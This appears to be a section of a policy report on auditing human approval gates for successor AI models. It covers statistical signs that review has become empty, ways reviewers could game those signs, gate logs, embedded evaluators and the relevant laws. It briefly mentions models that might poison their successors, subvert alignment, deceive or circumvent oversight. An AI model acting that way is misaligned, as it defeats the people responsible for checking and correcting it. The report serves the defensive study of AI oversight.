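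In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated account closures. The French regulator CNIL, in *Automated decisions*, attributes the finding to a complete absence of human intervention, so the case does little to help recognise token review. Uber says that its policies include human reviews and that it will appeal, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

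None of these legal tests includes a number. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but McClune complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) that nobody says how to carry it out or enforce it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is the right measure in principle, but a successor may cause serious harm only once, and an auditor should judge the oversight before that happens.

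### Combining the evidence

Bayes' theorem lets an auditor combine several pieces of evidence into one probability that a gate is empty. Suppose the auditor starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25. The gate then approves twelve successors in a row. If a working gate refuses 10% of candidates, an empty gate is about 3.54 times as likely as a working one to produce this record. The odds rise to 0.25 × 3.54 = 0.885, a probability of about 47%.

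The auditor now plants ten flaws, and the reviewers catch three. Suppose that reviewers catch 80% of planted flaws at a working gate and 20% at an empty one. (A strictly empty gate would flag sound and flawed reports equally often, so the 20% allows for a few lucky catches.) The result is more likely at an empty gate by a factor of

(0.2³ × 0.8⁷) / (0.8³ × 0.2⁷) = 4⁴ = 256

Ten planted flaws are far more informative than three years of approvals. Each miss multiplies the odds that the gate is empty by 4, and each catch divides them by 4. Three catches cancel three of the seven misses, so the remaining four multiply the odds by 256, from 0.885 to about 227, and the probability that the gate is empty is over 99%. If the reviewers had caught seven flaws, the probability would have fallen to 0.3%.

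But the figure of 99% is too high, because the calculation allows only two kinds of gate. Suppose the auditor had thought it 20% likely that the gate was empty, 40% likely that it was good, and 40% likely that it was mediocre, meaning that its reviewers catch half of all flaws. If good and mediocre gates both refuse 10% of candidates, the same evidence leaves a 75% chance that the gate is empty and a 25% chance that it is mediocre. The chance that it is good is only 0.2%, so the developer has to act either way.

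The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch or miss each flaw independently. If all ten flaws were scoring errors in one file, and a tired reviewer skimmed it, they might provide only as much evidence as five independent flaws. The factor would then be 4² = 16 instead of 256, and the probability in the two-gate version would be 93%.

The same problem arises between signs. Suppose that at a working gate 80% of reviews produce no objection, 10% produce an objection but end in approval, and 10% end in refusal, while an empty gate never records an objection. Twelve reviews without an objection are 14.6 times as likely at an empty gate as at a working one. Because every review without an objection also ended in approval, the twelve approvals add no evidence, and the factor of 14.6 alone gives a 78% probability that the gate is empty. An auditor who also multiplied by the 3.54 for twelve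 approvals would count the same evidence twice and get 93%.

For each new sign, an auditor should therefore ask how much more likely it is at an empty gate than at a working one, *given the signs already counted*. Nobody has the data to answer this well. It is probably best to rely on one strong measure of discrimination, such as the catch rate, and use review time, dissent and forecasts to help explain the result. The auditor should judge effect separately, because reviewers could catch all ten flaws at a gate where refusals change nothing.

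### Illustrative levels

The levels below are illustrative. They assume a panel of five reviewers and should change as soon as real data are available.

| Sign | Warning level | Failure level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Twelve approvals in a row | None from approvals alone. Five approved candidates prove seriously flawed and reviewers have refused none | A working gate that refuses 10% approves twelve in a row 28% of the time. One that catches half of flawed candidates misses five in a row 3% of the time |
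| Review time | Time-to-need ratio below 0.5 | Ratio below 0.25 | Below 0.25, reviewers have less than a one-in-four chance of reading the only page that shows a flaw |
| Recorded dissent | Ten reviews in a row without an objection | At two reviews in a row, two or more reviewers object privately, none does on the record, and nobody explains why | Silence can be sincere, but private objections that repeatedly vanish suggest pressure |
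| Effect of objections | Three serious objections in a row without a material change | Five in a row with neither a material change nor a written answer | If a working gate acts on half of serious objections, it ignores three in a row 12.5% of the time and five in a row 3% |
| Forecasts of behaviour | Skill score below zero on at least 40 questions | Below zero for two successors in a row, with the catch rate also at its warning level | Reviewers who forecast badly can still decide well if the tests are good |
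| Catch rate | 6 or fewer of 10 planted flaws | 4 or fewer of 10 | A working gate rarely scores this low, as the next table shows |

The catch rate also has one natural level that isn't arbitrary, which is zero for flaws that the automated checks had missed.

### False alarms and missed failures

A stricter failure level catches more empty gates but also fails more working ones. With ten planted flaws, and the same 80% and 20% catch rates as before, the trade-off is:

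| The gate fails if reviewers catch | Working gates that fail | Mediocre gates that fail | Empty gates that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0.1% | 17% | 12% |
| 4 or fewer | 0.6% | 38% | 3% |
| 5 or fewer | 3% | 62% | 0.6% |
| 6 or fewer | 12% | 83% | 0.1% |

Ten flaws are enough to separate good gates from empty ones, but no row works well for mediocre gates. Whether a mediocre gate should fail depends on how much harm an undetected flaw could do.

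The right level depends on the costs of the two mistakes. If *F* is the cost of acting against a working gate and *M* is the cost of leaving an empty one in place, the auditor should act when

P(empty) > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose an unnecessary investigation carries a loss of 1 unit, an unnecessary halt 10, and an undetected empty gate 20. An investigation is worthwhile when the probability that the gate is empty exceeds about 5%, and a halt when it exceeds 33%, which is why there are two levels. In the example, the initial 20% probability already justified an investigation, and the twelve approvals alone would have justified a halt.

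People will disagree widely about *M*. If an empty gate could let through a catastrophic model, *M* might be 1,000 units, and the auditor should halt at a probability of 1%. No gate's approval record could bring the probability below that, but a good test result could. If the reviewers had caught nine of the ten flaws, the probability in the two-gate version would have fallen from 47% to about one in 70,000. A very strict level therefore mainly requires better evidence, which a developer can get by testing its reviewers.

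Using several signs makes false alarms more common. If each of six signs wrongly fails a working gate 5% of the time, and they do so independently, at least one will fail it 26% of the time. If each does so 1% of the time, that drops to 6%. The signs actually overlap, which lowers both figures, but false alarms are still a good reason to set failure levels that a working gate would rarely reach, and to require a second sign where the first is weak.

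### How people could game the signs

Once a level has consequences, some people will look for ways around it. McClune cites a report that several contractors hired to grade AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for letting AI do the grading. Reviewers of a successor could similarly let AI do their reviewing.

| Trick | How it works | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Staged refusals | The developer submits a weak candidate that nobody meant to use, and reviewers refuse it | Count a refusal only if the developer had already committed staff, computing power or a launch date to the candidate |
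| Padded hours | Reviewers leave the file open or log time they didn't spend | Question them about randomly chosen pages, and compare their hours with their catch rates |
| Ritual dissent | Somebody raises a harmless objection at every review | Ask an outsider who doesn't know the outcome to rate each objection, and count only serious ones |
| Easy forecasts | Reviewers predict things that are almost certain | Let the auditor choose the questions, and drop any to which the baseline gives a probability above 95% or below 5% |

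Ritual dissent can make two signs look better than they should. If a reviewer asks for a clearer chart each time and the developer always provides it, the record shows both dissent and objections that led to changes. The outsider's rating corrects for this in both signs.

Lin and colleagues consider ritual box-checking a rational response to an employer that rewards speed and penalises friction. Reviewers who are asked the same question every time, such as whether they have any concerns, will soon answer it without thinking. Lin and colleagues recommend selectively asking specific questions, for example why this successor refuses fewer dangerous requests than the last. They would also give staff credit for time spent reconstructing the AI's reasoning and escalating problems. That could encourage people to escalate trivial matters, so the credit should depend on how good the concerns are.

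A developer could also aim just above each level. If its time-to-need ratio is 0.51 at every review, it is probably adjusting review time to stay above the level. The auditor can prevent this by estimating the hours needed beforehand and revealing the estimate only after the reviewers have logged their time. The test material should be kept secret, even though the levels are public. The catch rate is the hardest sign to game because the auditor chooses the flaws, though reviewers could still cheat if someone leaks the list of flaws.

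### What should follow a failure

A warning should lead to an investigation that includes a new planted-flaw test and has a deadline, perhaps a month. Development can continue in the meantime. If the gate reaches a failure level, its approvals should stop counting, and the candidate under review should wait until other reviewers who have passed the test have examined it. Someone also has to recheck the candidates the gate has approved since its last good result, starting with any that are helping to build the next model.

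The repair depends on the cause. Lin and colleagues list three responses for cases in which people can't meet the threshold:

- **Redesign the interaction.** If reviewers miss flaws after reading an AI's summary, they could record their own view before they see it.
- **Re-scope the human role.** If there is too much material to check, the developer could add a second review or limit what the successor may do.
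- **Reassign responsibility.** If the reviewers lack the skill, the task should go to people who have it.

Lin and colleagues also argue that responsibility should follow control. If management allows two days for a review that needs three weeks, management should take the blame for the failure, not the reviewers.

The developer should agree to the levels and their consequences before anyone sees the results, whoever enforces them. After a bad result, people with a launch at stake will look for reasons why it doesn't count, and some will be good reasons. An auditor who allowed explanations only for bad results would introduce the same bias that Anthropic did when it followed up on only the worrying answers in its Opus 4.6 staff survey.

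The number of retests needs a limit too. If a gate fails when it catches 4 or fewer of 10 flaws, a mediocre gate passes a single test 62% of the time. If the developer may try three times and keep the best result, the same gate passes 95% of the time.

Levels fixed in advance can turn out to be wrong, especially the first ones. The developer should be able to change them, but only for later candidates and with a published reason. The consequences also have to be ones that a company will still accept when a candidate fails. Anthropic, for example, has already weakened its original commitment to pause. A fresh review by different people takes a few weeks, so a developer is much more likely to go through with it than with an indefinite halt.

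## Who would keep the record and judge it

Comparing a gate with its warning and failure levels requires a record of what happened there. Currently, each developer largely decides what to record about its approvals and who can see the record.

### What to log at each gate

Eight kinds of entry are enough to compute all five signs. A company could publish part of most entries and show the rest only to an auditor or a government.

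| Entry | What the developer records | What it is for | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Every version a team puts to the gate, including withdrawn and resubmitted ones | Approval rate | Public, except the reasons for withdrawal |
| Files shown | Every document and test result that reviewers could open, with AI-written parts marked | Estimate of the hours needed | Auditor. The page count can be public |
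| Hours | Each reviewer's time on each file | Time-to-need ratio | Auditor. The total can be public |
| Private judgements | Each reviewer's verdict and reasons before any discussion | Gap between private and recorded dissent | Auditor. Yearly totals can be public |
| Objections | The text, the date and what would have satisfied the reviewer | Dissent and effect of objections | Auditor and government. The number and the outcomes can be public |
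| Forecasts | Each reviewer's probabilities, and the baseline | Skill score | Nobody until the results are known, then the public |
| Decision | Who decided, why, and the developer's plan on the day before any objection | Effect of objections | Public, except the plan |
| Changes | Any delay, restriction, retraining or cancellation, counted at launch and six months later | Effect of objections | Public |

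Private judgements need the most protection. If a company announced that all five reviewers had privately objected to a model, everyone would know what each of them thought. Even "two out of five" would lead colleagues to guess which two, and reviewers who expected this would stop writing honestly. A yearly total covering, say, 20 judgements on four successors reveals much less about any one person.

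The log is useful only if people write each entry when they make the decision it records. The developer can easily prove this with a hash function, which turns a text into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The developer sends the code to an outsider on the day of the entry and keeps the text. An auditor can later recompute the code and check that it matches the outsider's copy. A one-word entry such as "approve" would be easy to guess from its code, so the developer should add a long random number to each text before hashing it. If each code also covers the previous one, nobody can delete an entry without detection.

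A matching code doesn't prove that the entry was true when somebody wrote it, and it can't reveal missing entries. To find those, an auditor can use records the company needs for other purposes. If access logs show staff using 15 models and the log for the internal-use gate lists only 12 candidates, three models bypassed the gate.

### What redaction hides

Companies can't publish everything. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic points out that some information about its safety work would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants outside evaluators to see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

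The public may then see very little of the evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Auditors of a gate log should insist on the same right, so that readers know how much they are taking on trust. Less redaction is possible. After a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions it had marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

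Evaluators who can read the private version of a report can also see doubts that the public version leaves out. Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

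Approval records should need less redaction than research results. A count of refusals or review hours could embarrass a company but would hardly help a competitor train a model.

### Measures that developers could start collecting

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated research, four of which would supply much of what a gate log needs. They rate each measure for feasibility and for sensitivity, which reflects how much disclosure could harm or embarrass the company.

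| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI's part in each high-stakes decision | Low to moderate | High |
| Software that tracks how researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work, sorted by level of oversight | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| List of what AI systems may do with and without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

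The survey would cover whether an AI drafted the decision memo, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. It would also cover how people oversaw the AI. Chan and colleagues suggest adding the questions to existing sign-off procedures, such as those for training runs. Staff might understate the AI's role to protect their reputations, so an auditor should compare some answers with the files. Because the answers are sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. But totals conceal little in an industry with so few companies. If only two reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

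Time-tracking software could use AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. It would miss thinking done away from the computer, and staff may object to being watched. Chan and colleagues would report the average share of time spent on each activity, but a gate log must show the hours spent on a particular candidate. The software would therefore also have to record which file was open.

For the defect measure, a company would take a sample of AI-generated work and record whether a person reviewed each piece, how much AI helped with the review, and when any defects came to light. The results could easily mislead, because companies probably review their riskiest work most closely. Closely reviewed work could therefore show more defects than work nobody read, both because it was riskier and because somebody looked for them. A developer can avoid this by choosing at random which pieces get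 a close review, then later inspecting every piece in the sample with equal care.

The permission list is the easiest of the four to produce. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ from the list and that "human approval could be perfunctory". The list shows where a company requires approval, and the gate log helps show whether that approval has any effect.

The figures on automation that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 cover little of this record. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI at least "collaborates" on over 90% of its research and development, and OpenAI reported how fast its staff run experiments. Bodkin and colleagues mention no figures on AI's part in sign-offs or on defects by level of review.

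The closest thing to a public permission list is a post by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny places Anthropic on the third step of a scale of AI adoption, where people step in only for exceptions, and says the company is pushing towards the fourth, where Claude starts most agents. If that is accurate, Anthropic is deliberately reducing routine human approval of agents' work, which makes the few remaining points where a human must approve more important.

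### Five possible keepers

| Keeper | Access | Independence | Skill | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Very good, if the board supports it | Weak, since the company employs it | Good on procedures, less certain on AI research | Reports to the board |
| Board | Can demand anything, but relies on what managers bring it | Moderate | Usually limited | Can stop a release or replace the chief executive |
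| Embedded evaluators | Deep, but the company sets the terms | Moderate | High | Can publish, within limits |
| Outside auditors | Depends on the level of assurance | Good, if somebody else appoints them | High, but there are few of them | Can refuse a clean opinion |
| Regulators | Depends on the law | Strong | Varies | Can impose fines and sometimes restrict sales |

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2025), Jonas Schuett argues for an audit team that reports directly to the board instead of senior management. The team would look for weaknesses in how the company manages risk, give the board a more accurate picture and be a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett also warns that senior managers can capture such a team. Internal auditors are well placed to keep the daily log because they are on site and know the company's systems. They are less suitable as final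 judges, since a negative verdict could delay a launch that their employer wants.

A board has the most formal power, but may be unable to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and reversed the decision within a week, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Directors also meet only occasionally, so they need somebody else to check the record.

### How embedded evaluation has begun

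In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge seems weaker than the September promises, because a company could partner with an evaluator without giving it the same access as an employee.

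Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can follow the decisions that govern how models are built and deployed, and speak directly to staff. Such an evaluator could check nearly every entry in a gate log. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing only the finished model comes too late for some of the worst risks, such as a model that tries to poison its successor during internal use.

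In October six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. The company can't veto publication of their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). This is better than the veto Anthropic had over METR's earlier reviews, but a critical conclusion is much less persuasive if the company can remove most of the evidence for it.

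OpenAI began more cautiously. On November 16, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but considers the assessors credible and their work valuable.

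Two of the projects bear on approval indirectly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Reviewers rely on tests like these, so it would be valuable for them to learn if the tests are poor. But neither project, as described, examines how the reviewers reach their decisions.

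*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last problem is the most serious, and METR can't fix it through good conduct. METR's record on independence is better than Gyges suggests, since it has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and disclosed the extent of the redactions. Amodei now proposes that legislation should cover embedded evaluators, which could take the decision to revoke access away from the company.

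Evaluators, like reviewers, can fail because nobody acts on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. An auditor should therefore log evaluators' objections in the same way as reviewers' and trace what happened to them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls talk of auditing premature because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could verify, and the science of measuring these risks is immature. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but it applies much less to a gate log, because an auditor can establish who signed, how long they spent and what changed afterwards without settling any scientific question.

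### Outside auditors and assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance, from AAL-1 (limited) to AAL-4 (very high). According to Bodkin and colleagues, auditors at AAL-2 and above have deep access for months, study the company's governance and safety processes, and may interview staff about how those processes work in practice. AAL-2 is therefore probably the lowest level at which an auditor could judge an approval gate. An auditor who saw only the finished model would learn nothing about the hours reviewers spent or their private judgements.

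Existing standards require less. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but its audits check whether management processes exist, so an empty approval gate could pass. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, covers their independence and their access to models, data and documents, but it doesn't require access to the development process or to the people who do the work.

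Outside auditors also need money, and Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That could pay for a lot of expertise, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in models reaching the market. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Auditors would depend less on any one client if every developer paid a fee into a common fund that then paid the auditors.

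### What the law requires

By December 2026 three American states and the EU had laws on the largest AI developers, though not all of the duties had started.

| Law | Timing | Main duties and powers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
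| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers |

The dates and duties for the American laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for the Illinois audits come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

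None of the duties listed here requires a developer to report how often its reviewers approve, how long they take or what they object to, though two sets of rules touch on approval. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. As Chan and colleagues note, the framework must also cover risks from internal use, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, goes slightly further. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, describing how they decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. But the code is voluntary, and a developer could meet this requirement by describing a meeting where nobody had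 read the documents under review.

SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promised in its framework to log its reviewers' hours and objections, California could penalise it for failing to do so. But this gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. The Illinois audits may have the same weakness if auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own framework. The audits are also annual, so an auditor might discover that human approval had become empty only after reviewers had approved several more successors.

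*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but says the state still has to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and respond to AI that fully automates AI research. A state that wanted evidence on human approval could start by asking for the public items in the gate log.

Internal use is another weak point. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers believe the EU AI Act's research exemption covers companies' internal testing. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over the three gates before release.

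Whistleblowers can sometimes supply evidence that the law doesn't require. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a serious danger to the public or a violation of the act, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. A reviewer who saw managers skip a review promised in the framework could probably report it as a violation, but one who thought colleagues no longer read the files might struggle to show either a violation or a specific danger. The protection covers employees, so an embedded evaluator employed by another organisation probably needs a contract that provides it.

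### When the auditor's approval becomes empty

An auditor's signature can lose its meaning in the same ways as a reviewer's. METR has now accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in four reviews, but an auditor who rejected 10% of such conclusions would still accept all four 66% of the time. METR's written criticisms are much better evidence that it is paying attention. An auditor who had never published any criticisms would be more worrying.

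Rotation prevents auditors from becoming too comfortable with the people they audit. Bodkin and colleagues want new people to audit each team periodically, and anyone who helped with a piece of work to withdraw from judging it. But departing auditors take their knowledge with them. If a newcomer needs two months to learn a company's systems and leaves after six, they spend a third of their time training. Staggered terms would help, with one auditor staying on while another arrives. Rotating between auditing organisations is harder because there are so few. METR, for example, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

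If an outside body appoints the auditor, the developer cannot choose a lenient one. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal by Hadfield and Clark (2026) for governments to license private regulators to check developers' compliance. The licensing body would still have to resist lobbying from companies that prefer lenient auditors, but it could withdraw the licence of an auditor who missed obvious failures.

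Somebody must also review the auditors' work. Bodkin and colleagues would give this task to an audit review board, which would look for gaps in coverage, standards that drift apart and too much reliance on AI. The board could have a second team re-examine a random sample of the gates the first team passed, without seeing the first team's reasons. If a fifth of all those passes were wrong, and the second team recognised every mistake in its sample, a sample of ten would reveal at least one 89% of the time.

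The board could also test auditors by planting errors in copies of a gate log, such as an objection without an outcome or 40 hours of review logged for someone who was on holiday, and counting how many they find. It should publish each auditing organisation's results so that governments and the public can see which auditors' opinions deserve trust.
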